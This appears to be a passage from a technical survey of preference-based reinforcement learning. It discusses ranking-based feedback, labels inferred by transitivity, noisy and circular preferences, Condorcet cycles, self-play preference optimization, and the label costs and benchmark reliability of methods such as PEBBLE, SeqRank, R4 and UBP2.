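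$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\exp r_j}{\sum_{k=j}^{K} \exp r_k}$$

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

A full ranking contains more information than a single choice from the same options. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared the two in a driving simulation and a lunar landing game, with 25 queries each. The reward model learned faster from rankings, and ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five.

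Yet for years, the theory failed to show any benefit from longer rankings. The guarantees in several papers from 2023 and 2024 actually became worse as $K$ increased, by a factor of $K^2$ or $K^3$. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved the first guarantee that improves with $K$. In their setting, each round begins with a context, such as a prompt for a language model. The program chooses up to $K$ of the available answers, and a person ranks them. After $T$ rounds, the program must choose a good answer for each context. If every ranking has $K$ options, the expected shortfall in reward compared with the best choice is at most of order

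$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that becomes negligible when $T$ is large. Here $d$ is the number of features that describe an option, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Going from two options to ten would reduce the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy to a fifth. They also prove that no method can do better than order $d/(K\sqrt{T})$ in the worst case, which leaves room for a larger saving.

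The M-AUPO algorithm starts with the pair of options whose comparison is most uncertain under the current reward estimate. It then adds options one at a time, as long as the average uncertainty of the set doesn't fall. In a simulation with 100 options per context, the shortfall after 200 rounds was 0.04 with five options chosen this way and 0.08 with five chosen at random. A method that compared the apparent best option with a random one, much like best-so-far comparison, had a shortfall of 0.14, but it received only one comparison per round, whereas a ranking of five options contains ten. Performance also improved with larger sets on two datasets of questions with several candidate answers each, where a reward model, rather than people, ranked the answers.

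The guarantee is about the number of rounds, but ranking many options takes more work than comparing two. Sorting ten options by comparing two at a time takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. If every ranking took that many, a fivefold saving in rounds would require more than four times as many comparisons. Direct ranking saves human effort only if people can rank several options at a glance, which may be possible with still images or short texts but seems less likely with video clips. Hwang and colleagues designed SeqRank partly so that people would not have to remember several clips at once.

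Lee, Yi and Oh also show that splitting a ranking into pairs and training on them as if they were independent gives the same leading term in the guarantee as using the full Plackett–Luce formula. The split version performed slightly better in their simulation and took less computation. This gives some theoretical support to LiRE's use of pairs, even though the pairs from a single ranking depend on one another. The theory assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that choices are between single options, so it doesn't cover a neural reward model trained on clips from an agent that keeps changing.

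### Rankings from a vision-language model

Fatigue and memory matter less if a model does the ranking. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had the vision-language model GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five camera images by how close the robot in each was to completing its task. Ranking five images gives ten pairwise comparisons from one call to the model.

They trained agents on three Meta-World tasks. After an exploration stage, the program made four calls in each of 182 rounds, 728 in total. It drew the images at random from the replay buffer. The table gives success rates over five runs.

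| Labels from each call | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Ranking of three, split into 3 pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Ranking of four, split into 6 pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Ranking of five, split into 10 pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Ranking of three, Plackett–Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Ranking of four, Plackett–Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Ranking of five, Plackett–Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
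| True reward, no calls | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Collecting three to ten times as many pairs per call did not reliably improve results. Rankings of four did slightly better than single pairs on two tasks and slightly worse on the third. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs: on Door Close, the five runs with single pairs ranged from 0% to 100%. Katkuri and colleagues compared the Plackett–Luce formula with split pairs at each ranking size and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. With five runs, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

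In another test on Drawer Open, the program made only one call per round, asking for a ranking of three. The 182 rankings contained 546 pairs, three quarters as many as the 728 single pairs in the main experiment, but success fell from 89% with single pairs to 49% with Plackett–Luce and 55% with split pairs. The difference between single pairs and Plackett–Luce wasn't statistically significant, because some runs failed completely while others did well, but it is what one would expect if three pairs from one ranking are less useful than three separate comparisons.

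The short rankings may partly explain why the results differ from those of LiRE, whose lists each held about 47 clips. In LiRE's experiments, lists built from only two or ten answers didn't help on Lever Pull either. The model's mistakes may also have offset the benefit of the extra pairs, since ranking five similar-looking images is harder than choosing between two.

Choosing better images seems to have helped much more than extracting more pairs from each call. In a small follow-up on Drawer Open, again with one ranking of three per round, Katkuri and colleagues selected images from different stages of the task instead of at random. Over three runs, success rose from 27% to 93%. Random selection had averaged 49% over all five of its runs, so the true gain is probably smaller. Even measured from 49%, it is larger than any gain from using rankings instead of single pairs in the main experiment,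 and it required no additional labels.

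## When answers are noisy or preferences are circular

A label deduced by transitivity can be wrong for three reasons. The person may have answered a question wrongly. The person may really prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Or the answers may come from several people whose individual preferences are consistent but whose majority preferences are circular. Repeating the questions helps to tell these cases apart. When the same person answers again, a mistake usually disappears, whereas a circular preference tends to come back. A cycle that comes from combining several people's answers disappears when one person answers all three questions.

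### How slips build up

Suppose a person answers correctly 90% of the time and mistakes are independent. The person answers that A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, so the program infers that A beats D. The chance that all three answers are correct is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. If they are, the inferred label is correct too, so its accuracy is at least about 73%. For a chain of ten answers, this lower bound falls to about 35%.

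The true accuracy is higher, because the inferred label can be right even when an answer is wrong. For example, if the person has mixed up A and B, both may still be better than D. If all 24 orders of the four clips were equally likely beforehand and the answers form this chain, the inferred label is right about 82% of the time, which is still less accurate than asking about A and D directly.

The bound is also pessimistic if most mistakes happen on close pairs, since the two ends of a long chain usually differ a lot. Careless mistakes on easy pairs do more damage. Suppose that in the earlier best-so-far session, with true rewards of 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10, the only mistake is choosing 3 over 8. The program then ranks 3 above all six earlier clips, which is wrong for 8, 5, 6 and 4. When 7 beats 3, the program also ranks 7 above 8, so one mistake has produced five wrong labels out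 of 37. That share is only slightly worse than one wrong answer in nine, but four of the five labels overrate the same clip, so they reinforce one another in training.

### How strong an inferred preference should be

Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. If a person chooses A over B with probability 0.7 and B over C with probability 0.6, the odds are 7/3 and 3/2, so

$$\frac{P(A \succ C)}{P(C \succ A)} = \frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 3.5, \qquad P(A \succ C) = \frac{3.5}{4.5} \approx 0.78$$

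Recording the inferred label as certain overstates this preference. The odds imply a reward gap of $\ln 3.5 \approx 1.25$, but training on a label of 1 keeps widening the gap.

The program also records direct answers as certain, but 22% of them would favour C and narrow the gap. Inferred labels can balance out in the same way over many sessions. The answers form the chain A, B, C with probability $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$ and the reverse chain with probability $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$, which again gives odds of 3.5. A single session, however, has only one chain, and the inferred label counts the same two answers a second time.

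Without the Bradley–Terry model, much less follows. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, set out the standard definitions. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with a probability of at least one half. Then

- *weak stochastic transitivity* requires that A beats C with a probability of at least one half;
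- *strong stochastic transitivity* requires that A beats C with a probability at least as high as the larger of the other two.

The Bradley–Terry model implies the strong form of transitivity. In the example, the strong form requires the probability of choosing A over C to be at least 0.7, while the weak form allows 0.5. At 0.5, an inferred label favoring A would be consistent with the weak form but would not help predict the person's answer.

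The strong form of transitivity often fails when a language model gives the answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations in every combination of model and dataset it tested, even after controlling for prompt wording and option order. A program that deduces labels from a model's answers therefore shouldn't assume that a longer chain means a stronger preference.

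### Do individuals have circular preferences?

A sensible rule can produce a cycle. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) gives the example of an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer chooses the higher scorer, and otherwise the more experienced applicant. Suppose X scores 120 and has six years of experience, Y scores 122 and has four, and Z scores 124 and has two. The employer prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but Z to X. A person judging robot clips could form the same kind of cycle by comparing speed first, and smoothness only when the speeds seem equal.

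Tversky tested this with five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning \$5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning \$4.00. Discs showed the chances without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay out. From 18 students, Tversky selected eight whose choices in a trial session suggested a cycle. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Six violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. One student chose the higher payoff 75% to 85% of the time when comparing neighbouring gambles, but chose the better chance of winning 85% of the time when comparing the two extremes.

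Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that such data don't show circular preferences. Their example is a professor who always picks the nearest of three meeting places but teaches in a different building each day:

| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | B | C |
| Wednesday | B | C | A |
| Friday | C | A | B |

Over many weeks, the professor picks A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time and C over A two thirds of the time. Yet on any given day the ranking is perfectly consistent. If a person's answers come from a changing mixture of consistent rankings, their probabilities must satisfy

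$$P(A \succ C) \ge P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - 1$$

The professor's choices just meet this condition, since $2/3 + 2/3 - 1 = 1/3$.

Regenwetter and colleagues then tested whether real choices violate it. Only one of Tversky's eight students violated it significantly. In 107 data sets pooled across people, they found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unselected students and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 tests showed a significant violation, both from the same student.

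Other researchers dispute this reading. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts it with a model in which people have fixed preferences within a block of questions and make random errors. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a known mathematical paradox, in which A usually pays more than B, B usually pays more than C, and C usually pays more than A. They found that cycles could be the most common pattern of preferences, even after considering explanations based on randomness. Stable personal cycles therefore seem possible but uncommon, except with options built to produce them. Most of this evidence comes from gambles, so it is a rough guide at best to how people judge clips of robots.

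Whether cycles are real or come from a changing mixture of preferences matters less for inferred labels, which can be wrong in either case. If the professor answers "A over B" on Monday and "B over C" on Wednesday, the program infers A over C, but the professor would disagree two days out of three. Likewise, a program that chained the usual choices of Tversky's student would get the preference between the two extreme gambles wrong 85% of the time. Under the mixture model, if someone prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.9 each, they must prefer A to C with probability at least 0.8. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.3. Collecting a whole chain in one sitting makes such errors less likely, because the person's standards have less time to change.

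### Circles that appear only in a group

The professor's three days can just as well be three people. If one person ranks the clips A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, every pair has a two-to-one majority:

| Pair | Who prefers the first clip | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | The first and third people | A |
| B or C | The first and second people | B |
| C or A | The second and third people | C |

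This is a *Condorcet cycle*, and no reward can reproduce it, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no tied votes, a reward that agrees with every majority exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. Without a cycle, the majorities form a ranking, and any rewards that decrease from the top of the ranking to the bottom agree with every majority.

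They also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of options $n$ grows. With three or more people who each rank the options at random,

$$P(\text{cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The case of three people shows why. For any three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings form a cycle, or one in 18. Separate groups of three options are independent, so the chance of avoiding a cycle in all of them is $(17/18)^{n/3}$ when $n$ is a multiple of three. With 300 options, this is about 0.3%. Liu and colleagues extend the result to people who tend to favour some options, as long as no option is too much more popular than another.

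A single cycle among thousands of comparisons is enough to satisfy the theorem, so it doesn't show that cycles are common in practice. In the random case with three people, an average of one in 18 groups of three options is cyclic, however many options there are. People also agree about many clips. If everyone thinks a fall is worse than a steady walk, no cycle of three clips can include both.

Pooling different people's answers is riskier when the program infers labels from them. If different people answer "A or B?" and "B or C?", the program may infer a preference that most of them reject. Building each chain from one person's answers avoids this problem. It requires no extra answers in total, but each person has to answer enough questions to form a chain, and the labels from different people may still contradict one another. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) draws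 the same conclusion from a similar example, in which the Bradley–Terry assumption is valid only for data from a single person. Keeping each person's chain together also helps show how preferences differ among people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that rankings of three or more options can reveal these differences, but separate two-way answers can't.

### Testing whether one reward can fit

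Agreeing with every majority is easier than matching every probability. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives the exact test for matching the probabilities. Take the *log-odds* of each preference, $\ell_{AB} = \ln\big(P(A \succ B)/P(B \succ A)\big)$, and add them up around a cycle. A Bradley–Terry reward fits perfectly if and only if the total is zero for every cycle of compared options:

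$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = 0$$

With probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.78, the sum of the log-odds is about $0.85 + 0.41 - 1.25 = 0$. In the Condorcet cycle, each term is $\ln 2$, so the total is about 2.08.

The test can fail even when the majority picks the better clip in every pair. Xing attributes this to some differences being easier to notice than others. Suppose A is the best clip, B the next and C the worst. People choose A over B 55% of the time and A over C 55% of the time, but B over C 73% of the time, because the flaw in C stands out next to B. The log-odds of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to about 1. They would have to add up to 0 for a reward to fit, so no reward does.

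Training still produces a reward that ranks B first. When each pair appears equally often in the questions, a Bradley–Terry fit orders the options by their overall win rate, which is 59% for B and 55% for A. The fitted totals are about 0.63 for B, 0.52 for A and 0 for C. More answers to the same mix of questions wouldn't change this result.

A different mix of pairs could put one option first. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training finds the reward whose predicted probabilities are closest in KL divergence to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If A were compared with B three times as often as either was compared with C, the fit would put A first. Inferred labels change these weights because they add pairs that the program never asked about. They also hide the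 circular preferences that the test is meant to find, because a program that deduces that A beats C has no independent answer that could reveal a cycle.

Xing applied the test to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. The data covered 32 models and 15,001 votes, not counting ties. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone ($p = 0.008$). Even so, the best set of single scores for the models lost only about 0.0013 bits per vote after correcting for noise. Xing warns that pooling different people and prompts could have caused the cycles, so they aren't clear evidence of limited attention.

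### Repairs and what they cost

One fix that requires no extra answers is to let people say that two clips are equally good. If someone has to compare three equal clips in pairs and picks at random, the answers form a cycle a quarter of the time. Otherwise they form a meaningless ranking, which is worse because the program can't detect it. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend allowing ties for this reason. However, a tie gives little information about which behaviour to reward, and a chain of ties can link two clips that differ in quality.

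Shorter chains also require no extra answers, but they produce fewer labels. If the program infers labels only from chains of two answers, the lower bound on the accuracy of those labels is 81% when answers are 90% accurate. In a long session, SeqRank's sequential version falls only from 1.44 pairs per answer to 1.33, because most of its chains are short. The best-so-far version falls from 2 to 1.5 and loses half of its inferred labels.

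Repeating a question requires another answer, so it matters which questions to repeat. The table continues the example of A, B, C and D, with each answer having an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

| Way to label A against D | Answers used for this | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Infer it from one answer per link | None beyond the original three | At least 73% |
| Ask about each link three times and take majorities | Six more | At least 92% |
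| Ask about A and D once | One more | 90% |
| Ask about A and D three times and take the majority | Three more | 97% |

Asking one direct question is the best use of feedback, and it also tests the chain. If all orders were equally likely beforehand and the direct answer agrees with the inferred label, the chance that the label is right rises from 82% to 98%. If they disagree, the program can drop the inferred label or ask about the links.

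A pair needs more repeated answers when the difference between its clips is hard to see. By Xing's lower bound, getting the direction of the preference wrong at most 10% of the time takes at least 4 answers if each is right 70% of the time, and at least 64 if each is right 55% of the time. If people can't see the difference at all, no number of answers will help, and showing them slower clips would be a better use of their time.

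*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large set of preference data for language models and a way to find suspect labels without asking people about all of them. When labels form a cycle that contradicts a trusted reward model, the program corrects them or gives them less weight. People then have to give fewer answers, but the method needs a reward model that is already reliable.

*Soft labels* record an inferred preference as a probability, such as 0.78, instead of 1, but this probability is hard to estimate. One answer per link isn't enough to tell whether the link's probability is 0.7 or 0.95, and estimating a probability near 0.7 to within about 0.1 takes about 20 answers. The current reward model can supply the probabilities without further answers, but the soft label then equals the model's own prediction, so training on it changes nothing. A compromise that needs fewer answers is to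 assume one error rate for all answers and give longer chains labels closer to 0.5.

### Learning without a reward

None of these repairs helps if the cycle is real. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) drop the reward model and look for a *Minimax Winner*, a mixture of behaviours that no alternative beats more than half the time. In the Condorcet cycle, this means choosing A, B and C a third of the time each. If one behaviour beats all the others, the Minimax Winner is that behaviour.

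Their method is called Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). It finds the mixture by making the agent compete with its own recent behaviour:

1. The agent completes a trajectory with its current policy.
2. A teacher compares it with each trajectory in a queue of the agent's 10 to 100 most recent ones.
3. The average result of these comparisons becomes the trajectory's reward, divided equally among its steps.
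4. An ordinary algorithm such as SAC updates the policy, and the new trajectory replaces the oldest one in the queue.

If the agent settles on A, C starts to win most comparisons and earns more reward, so the agent moves towards C, and later towards B. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies over training approaches a Minimax Winner, though the last policy may still cycle among A, B and C.

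In a test with three simulated groups of people whose pooled preferences over three options were circular, SPO came very close to the Minimax Winner, whereas a reward model typically led the policy to choose a single option every time. On Control Suite tasks where the preferences came from a hidden reward, SPO learned at least as fast as the reward model. When some answers were reversed at random, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks. A reward model reduces the effect of such errors by averaging over many answers, but SPO has no way to do this. SPO is therefore useful for circular preferences but a poor choice if the only problem is careless mistakes.

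SPO also needs far more comparisons than PEBBLE, which used at most 1,400 on its locomotion tasks. A million steps in episodes of 1,000 steps produce 1,000 trajectories. SPO compares each one with a queue of 10 to 100 others, which requires 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons. Swamy and colleagues assume that the teacher is easy to query and say that their work isn't about query efficiency.

With human labels, the practical approach is to train a *preference model*, which predicts which of two behaviours a person would choose, and use its predictions for the comparisons. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a preference model that can represent circular preferences. In its simplest form, each option is a point on a circle, and the score of one option against another is the sine of the angle between them. Three options spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which A beats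 B, B beats C and C beats A.

This flexibility requires more labels because the model has more to learn. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies preference models that score a pair through a table of interactions between the options' features. With 50 features, a linear reward has 50 unknown weights, while an unrestricted table has 1,225. The paper assumes a simpler structure with fewer free values, but its guarantee for one algorithm still worsens with the fourth power of the number of features. That guarantee is an upper bound, so the real requirement may be much lower. Comparing every pair also takes more computation, which in early pairwise models grows with the square of the number of answers being ranked (*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, 2026).

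## What each method costs, and how far the measurements can be trusted

A method that needs fewer human answers on a new task may have used more of them on earlier tasks, or it may need extra computation or rely on an assumption that can turn out false. The table lists these requirements for the main methods. The amounts of feedback are the ones researchers chose to test, not the smallest that would work.

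| Method | Answers on the new task | Answers beforehand | Different segments seen per 100 answers | Added computation | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 400 to 1,400 for locomotion, 2,500 to 50,000 for manipulation | None | 200 | Exploration stage, rescoring of stored experience | None beyond Bradley–Terry |
| SURF | 100 for Walker walking, 400 for Window Open | None | 200 | 10 to 100 unlabelled pairs for each labelled one | Confident predictions are right, and crops keep their label |
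| QPA | 100 to 10,000 | None | 200 | Less than PEBBLE, since it needs no ensemble | Recent behaviour is the most useful to ask about |
| Meta-Reward-Net | 100 to 10,000 | None | 200 | A trial update every 1,000 to 10,000 steps | The Q-value at a segment's start reflects the preference |
| Few-shot preference learning | 200 to 2,500 | 1.5 million, all scripted | 200 | Meta-training, then readaptation after every session | The new task resembles the old ones |
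| PEARL | None | Labels on a source task | None | A transport plan | Distances between trajectories match across tasks |
| PrefO2O | None | 100 per source task | None | Three more networks, a transport plan for every batch | People have similar reasons for their preferences on both tasks |
| SeqRank | 200 to 40,000 | None | 101 | Almost none | Answers are transitive |
| LiRE | 200 to 1,000 | None | About 47 | Almost none | Answers are transitive, including ties |

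SeqRank and LiRE still show two clips for every question, so they save viewing time only if the person remembers the clip they have already seen.

### When pretraining pays for itself

Suppose pretraining costs $P$ labels and cuts each new task from $n$ labels to $m$. After $k$ new tasks, the total is $P + km$ labels instead of $kn$, so pretraining pays off after

$$k = \frac{P}{n-m}$$

tasks. In the main experiment of Hejna and Sadigh, $P$ was 1.5 million. PEBBLE needed about 20 times their budget to do as well on the new tasks, which gives $n$.

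| New task | $m$ | $n$ | Tasks of this kind needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close or Door Close | 200 | 4,000 | 395 |
| Door Unlock or Button Press | 500 | 10,000 | 158 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 20,000 | 79 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 50,000 | 32 |
| Average of all six | 817 | 16,333 | 97 |

At three to five seconds per label, one person would need between 1,250 and 2,080 hours to provide 1.5 million labels. Here, a script produced them from existing reward functions. If only human answers are counted, $P$ was zero and the method saved human labeling from its first task. The break-even point matters when people have to label the source tasks too.

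*PrefO2O*, from October 2026, criticises this pretraining for needing thousands of labels on each of about ten source tasks. This understates the actual number, which was 150,000 per task. The paper later puts the total at roughly ten thousand, which is 150 times too low. If that total were correct, pretraining would save labels overall by the first new task of average difficulty.

It is unclear how many source labels the method needs. It performed poorly with 300 labels in the *PrefO2O* experiments. The smallest set that Hejna and Sadigh used had 48,000, for a jointed arm reaching for a hidden goal. If 48,000 were enough for the Meta-World tasks, the average break-even point would fall from 97 tasks to four.

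The value of $n$ should come from the best alternative, which may not be PEBBLE. SURF solved Window Open with 400 labels. If it also needed 400 on Window Close, pretraining would save only 200 labels per task and take 7,500 tasks to save as many labels as it used. PrefO2O uses 300 source labels and none on the new task, so it saves labels overall on the first task that would otherwise need more than 300, provided the transferred labels are good enough.

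### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

Two papers can report very different scores for the same method on the same task with the same number of labels. On Hammer with 10,000 labels, Meta-Reward-Net succeeded 31% of the time in the SeqRank experiments and 7.5% of the time in *UBP2*. The scores differ partly because *UBP2* averages success over the whole training run, so a method that learns late gets a low score even if it finishes well. Some of the difference is also due to chance, since the standard deviation between runs in the SeqRank experiments was 25 percentage points.

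QPA's results vary even more. On the task of making a humanoid stand, it earned an average return of 467 in its own paper but only 6 in a later comparison, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026). Budgets, query schedules and segment lengths differ between papers, and any of these can change a result. Authors also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. *UBP2*, for example, tuned its method's planning horizon separately for each task, which would be hard to do when training a robot without a known reward.

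Comparisons within a paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers, but even these usually rely on a scripted teacher that never makes mistakes.

### What happens when the teacher isn't perfect

In the B-Pref benchmark (2021), Lee and colleagues gave the scripted teacher some human weaknesses. They replaced its fixed rule with a probability:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\big)}$$

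Here $H$ is the segment length, $\beta$ controls how consistent the teacher is, and $\gamma$ controls how much it remembers of the start of a clip. The benchmark changes one thing at a time to produce five imperfect teachers:

- The inconsistent teacher has $\beta = 1$, so it often chooses the worse of two similar clips but rarely gets a clear case wrong.
- The mistaken teacher reverses 10% of its answers at random, including easy ones.
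- The short-sighted teacher has $\gamma = 0.9$. In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps then carry about 65% of the weight.
- The skipping teacher refuses to answer if both clips are poor.
- The fifth teacher calls two clips equal if their total rewards are close.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and their PPO version of the 2017 method on four tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well when every label was correct, but often performed poorly with the teachers who were inconsistent or made mistakes. PEBBLE did better than the PPO version in most tests. On four-legged walking, teachers who skipped questions or declared ties gave better results than a perfect teacher who always chose a winner.

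B-Pref tested only these two methods, and most of the others came later, so it doesn't show which label-saving method is harmed most by bad answers. Methods that use each answer more than once are probably more vulnerable. For example, a wrong answer enters both losses in Meta-Reward-Net and can produce several wrong inferred labels in SeqRank.

Real people differ from scripted labellers in ways that random errors don't capture. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues trained a simulated walker to stand, walk and run, using 1,000 labels per task (*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, 2024). Each human label was the majority choice of 50 people. The table shows the agent's return as a share of SAC's return on the true reward, averaged over each period.

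| Period | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last round of questions | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

In a separate test after the first round, when the clips looked mostly random, human labels gave better results than scripted ones on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people become less able to guide the agent as its behaviour approaches the goal. Careless mistakes probably don't explain this, since a majority of 50 people would correct most of them. Training only on pairs with strong agreement didn't meaningfully improve performance.

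However, the evaluation favours scripted labels because it uses the same reward function that produced them. People asked to teach the robot to walk taught it to run, with both feet leaving the ground, so some of the gap may come from their different idea of the task. Either way, experiments with scripted labels probably overestimate how good the final behaviour would be with human labels, though they may be a fair guide to early learning.

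Predicting the labels accurately doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Tien, He and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons. The models predicted unseen preferences accurately, but the resulting policies scored far below policies trained on the true reward, even though the learned rewards rated them higher. A paper that reports only label accuracy may therefore miss the most important failure.

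### Rating one clip at a time

Comparing two clips requires watching both. R4, the method that Kharyal and colleagues introduced in January 2026, asks a person to rate a single clip instead, for example as bad, neutral or good. The program takes one clip from each of the $n$ rating classes, computes the total reward that the model predicts for each, and ranks the clips by these totals. The loss is the average squared difference between a clip's rank $\hat R$ and its rating $c$:

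$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(\hat R(\tau_i) - c(\tau_i)\big)^2$$

If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1+0+1)/3 \approx 0.67$. The program uses a smooth approximation of the ranks so it can calculate gradients.

Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with PEBBLE, SURF and QPA on six Control Suite tasks, with five runs each. The table gives average final returns.

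| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, standing | 154 | 293 | 215 | 594 |
| Walker, walking | 246 | 367 | 627 | 737 |
| Cheetah, running | 464 | 496 | 502 | 748 |
| Four-legged, walking | 107 | 142 | 59 | 501 |
| Four-legged, running | 215 | 120 | 63 | 451 |
| Humanoid, standing | 30 | 5 | 6 | 537 |

The budget counted rating one clip as equal to comparing two, so R4's teacher judged half as many clips as the other methods' teachers. R4 still had the highest average on every task. Its query schedule doesn't explain the lead, because when Kharyal and colleagues gave the other methods the same schedule, their performance stayed about the same or got worse.

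The script sorted clips into 10 to 17 ranges of true return, so one scripted rating could provide about four bits of information, compared with at most one bit from a choice between two clips. People may not be able to rate clips that precisely. In a trial, eight people chose their own scales of 4 to 12 classes and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. R4 still outperformed an earlier rating method with these ratings, but the trial didn't include PEBBLE, SURF or QPA.

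The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports $p = 0.005$ for the 110-point lead over QPA on Walker walking. With five runs and standard deviations of 173 and 199, $p$ should be closer to 0.4, so the test seems to have counted episodes from the same run as independent. The tests on the whole learning curve are more convincing. By the paper's threshold, R4 learned significantly faster than all three comparison-based methods on two tasks, four-legged running and humanoid standing.

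On Cheetah, too, a good reward model produced a worse agent. PEBBLE's reward model ranked its training trajectories much as the true reward did, with an agreement of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. R4's model reached only 0.60, but its agent ran much faster.

Kharyal and colleagues also cite a review of research from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors.

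### Planning without earlier data

*UBP2*, from June 2026, saves labels by collecting better experience. It starts with no recordings, pretrained reward model or knowledge of how the robot moves. It learns a reward model, a Q-function and a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.

Until the label budget runs out, the program plans every action. It simulates 512 sequences of 7 or 11 actions and improves them over six rounds, which takes about 21,500 to 33,800 simulated steps for each real one. A sequence scores well if it leads to high predicted reward or to situations where the learned models' predictions differ. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, then the program plans again. After the budget runs out, an ordinary policy chooses the actions.

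On ten Meta-World tasks with 500 to 10,000 scripted labels, UBP2 averaged 76.1% success over training, compared with 61.6% for Meta-Reward-Net. Without either the uncertainty bonuses or the new way of choosing queries, UBP2 averaged 62.6%, so planning with a dynamics model helped very little by itself. Restoring only the bonuses raised the average to 69.3%.

All the methods had the same budgets, so these results show that UBP2 performed better with a given number of labels, but not how many labels it would save. The comparison also left out PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. When the robot learned from camera images instead of exact measurements, methods without a dynamics model did better than UBP2 at making the Cheetah run.

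### Ten questions about a fixed dataset

If recordings of a robot already exist, the program can choose the most useful questions about them. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, used only ten answers per task. Their method trains several reward models and a value function $V$ for each. It then looks for the two clips whose relative value the value functions $V_i$ and $V_j$ disagree about most:

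$$\max_{\tau_1,\tau_2}\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|$$

Suppose one function gives the two clips values of 10 and 5, and the other gives them 4 and 8. The score is $|(10-4)-(5-8)| = 9$, because the functions rank the clips in opposite orders. If the values were 10 and 8 from one function and 4 and 2 from the other, the score would be zero. Both functions would rate the first clip higher by 2, so the question would not help to choose between the functions.

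After the ten answers, the program also lowers the discount factor for transitions whose value is especially uncertain. This limits the damage from rewards that are too high.

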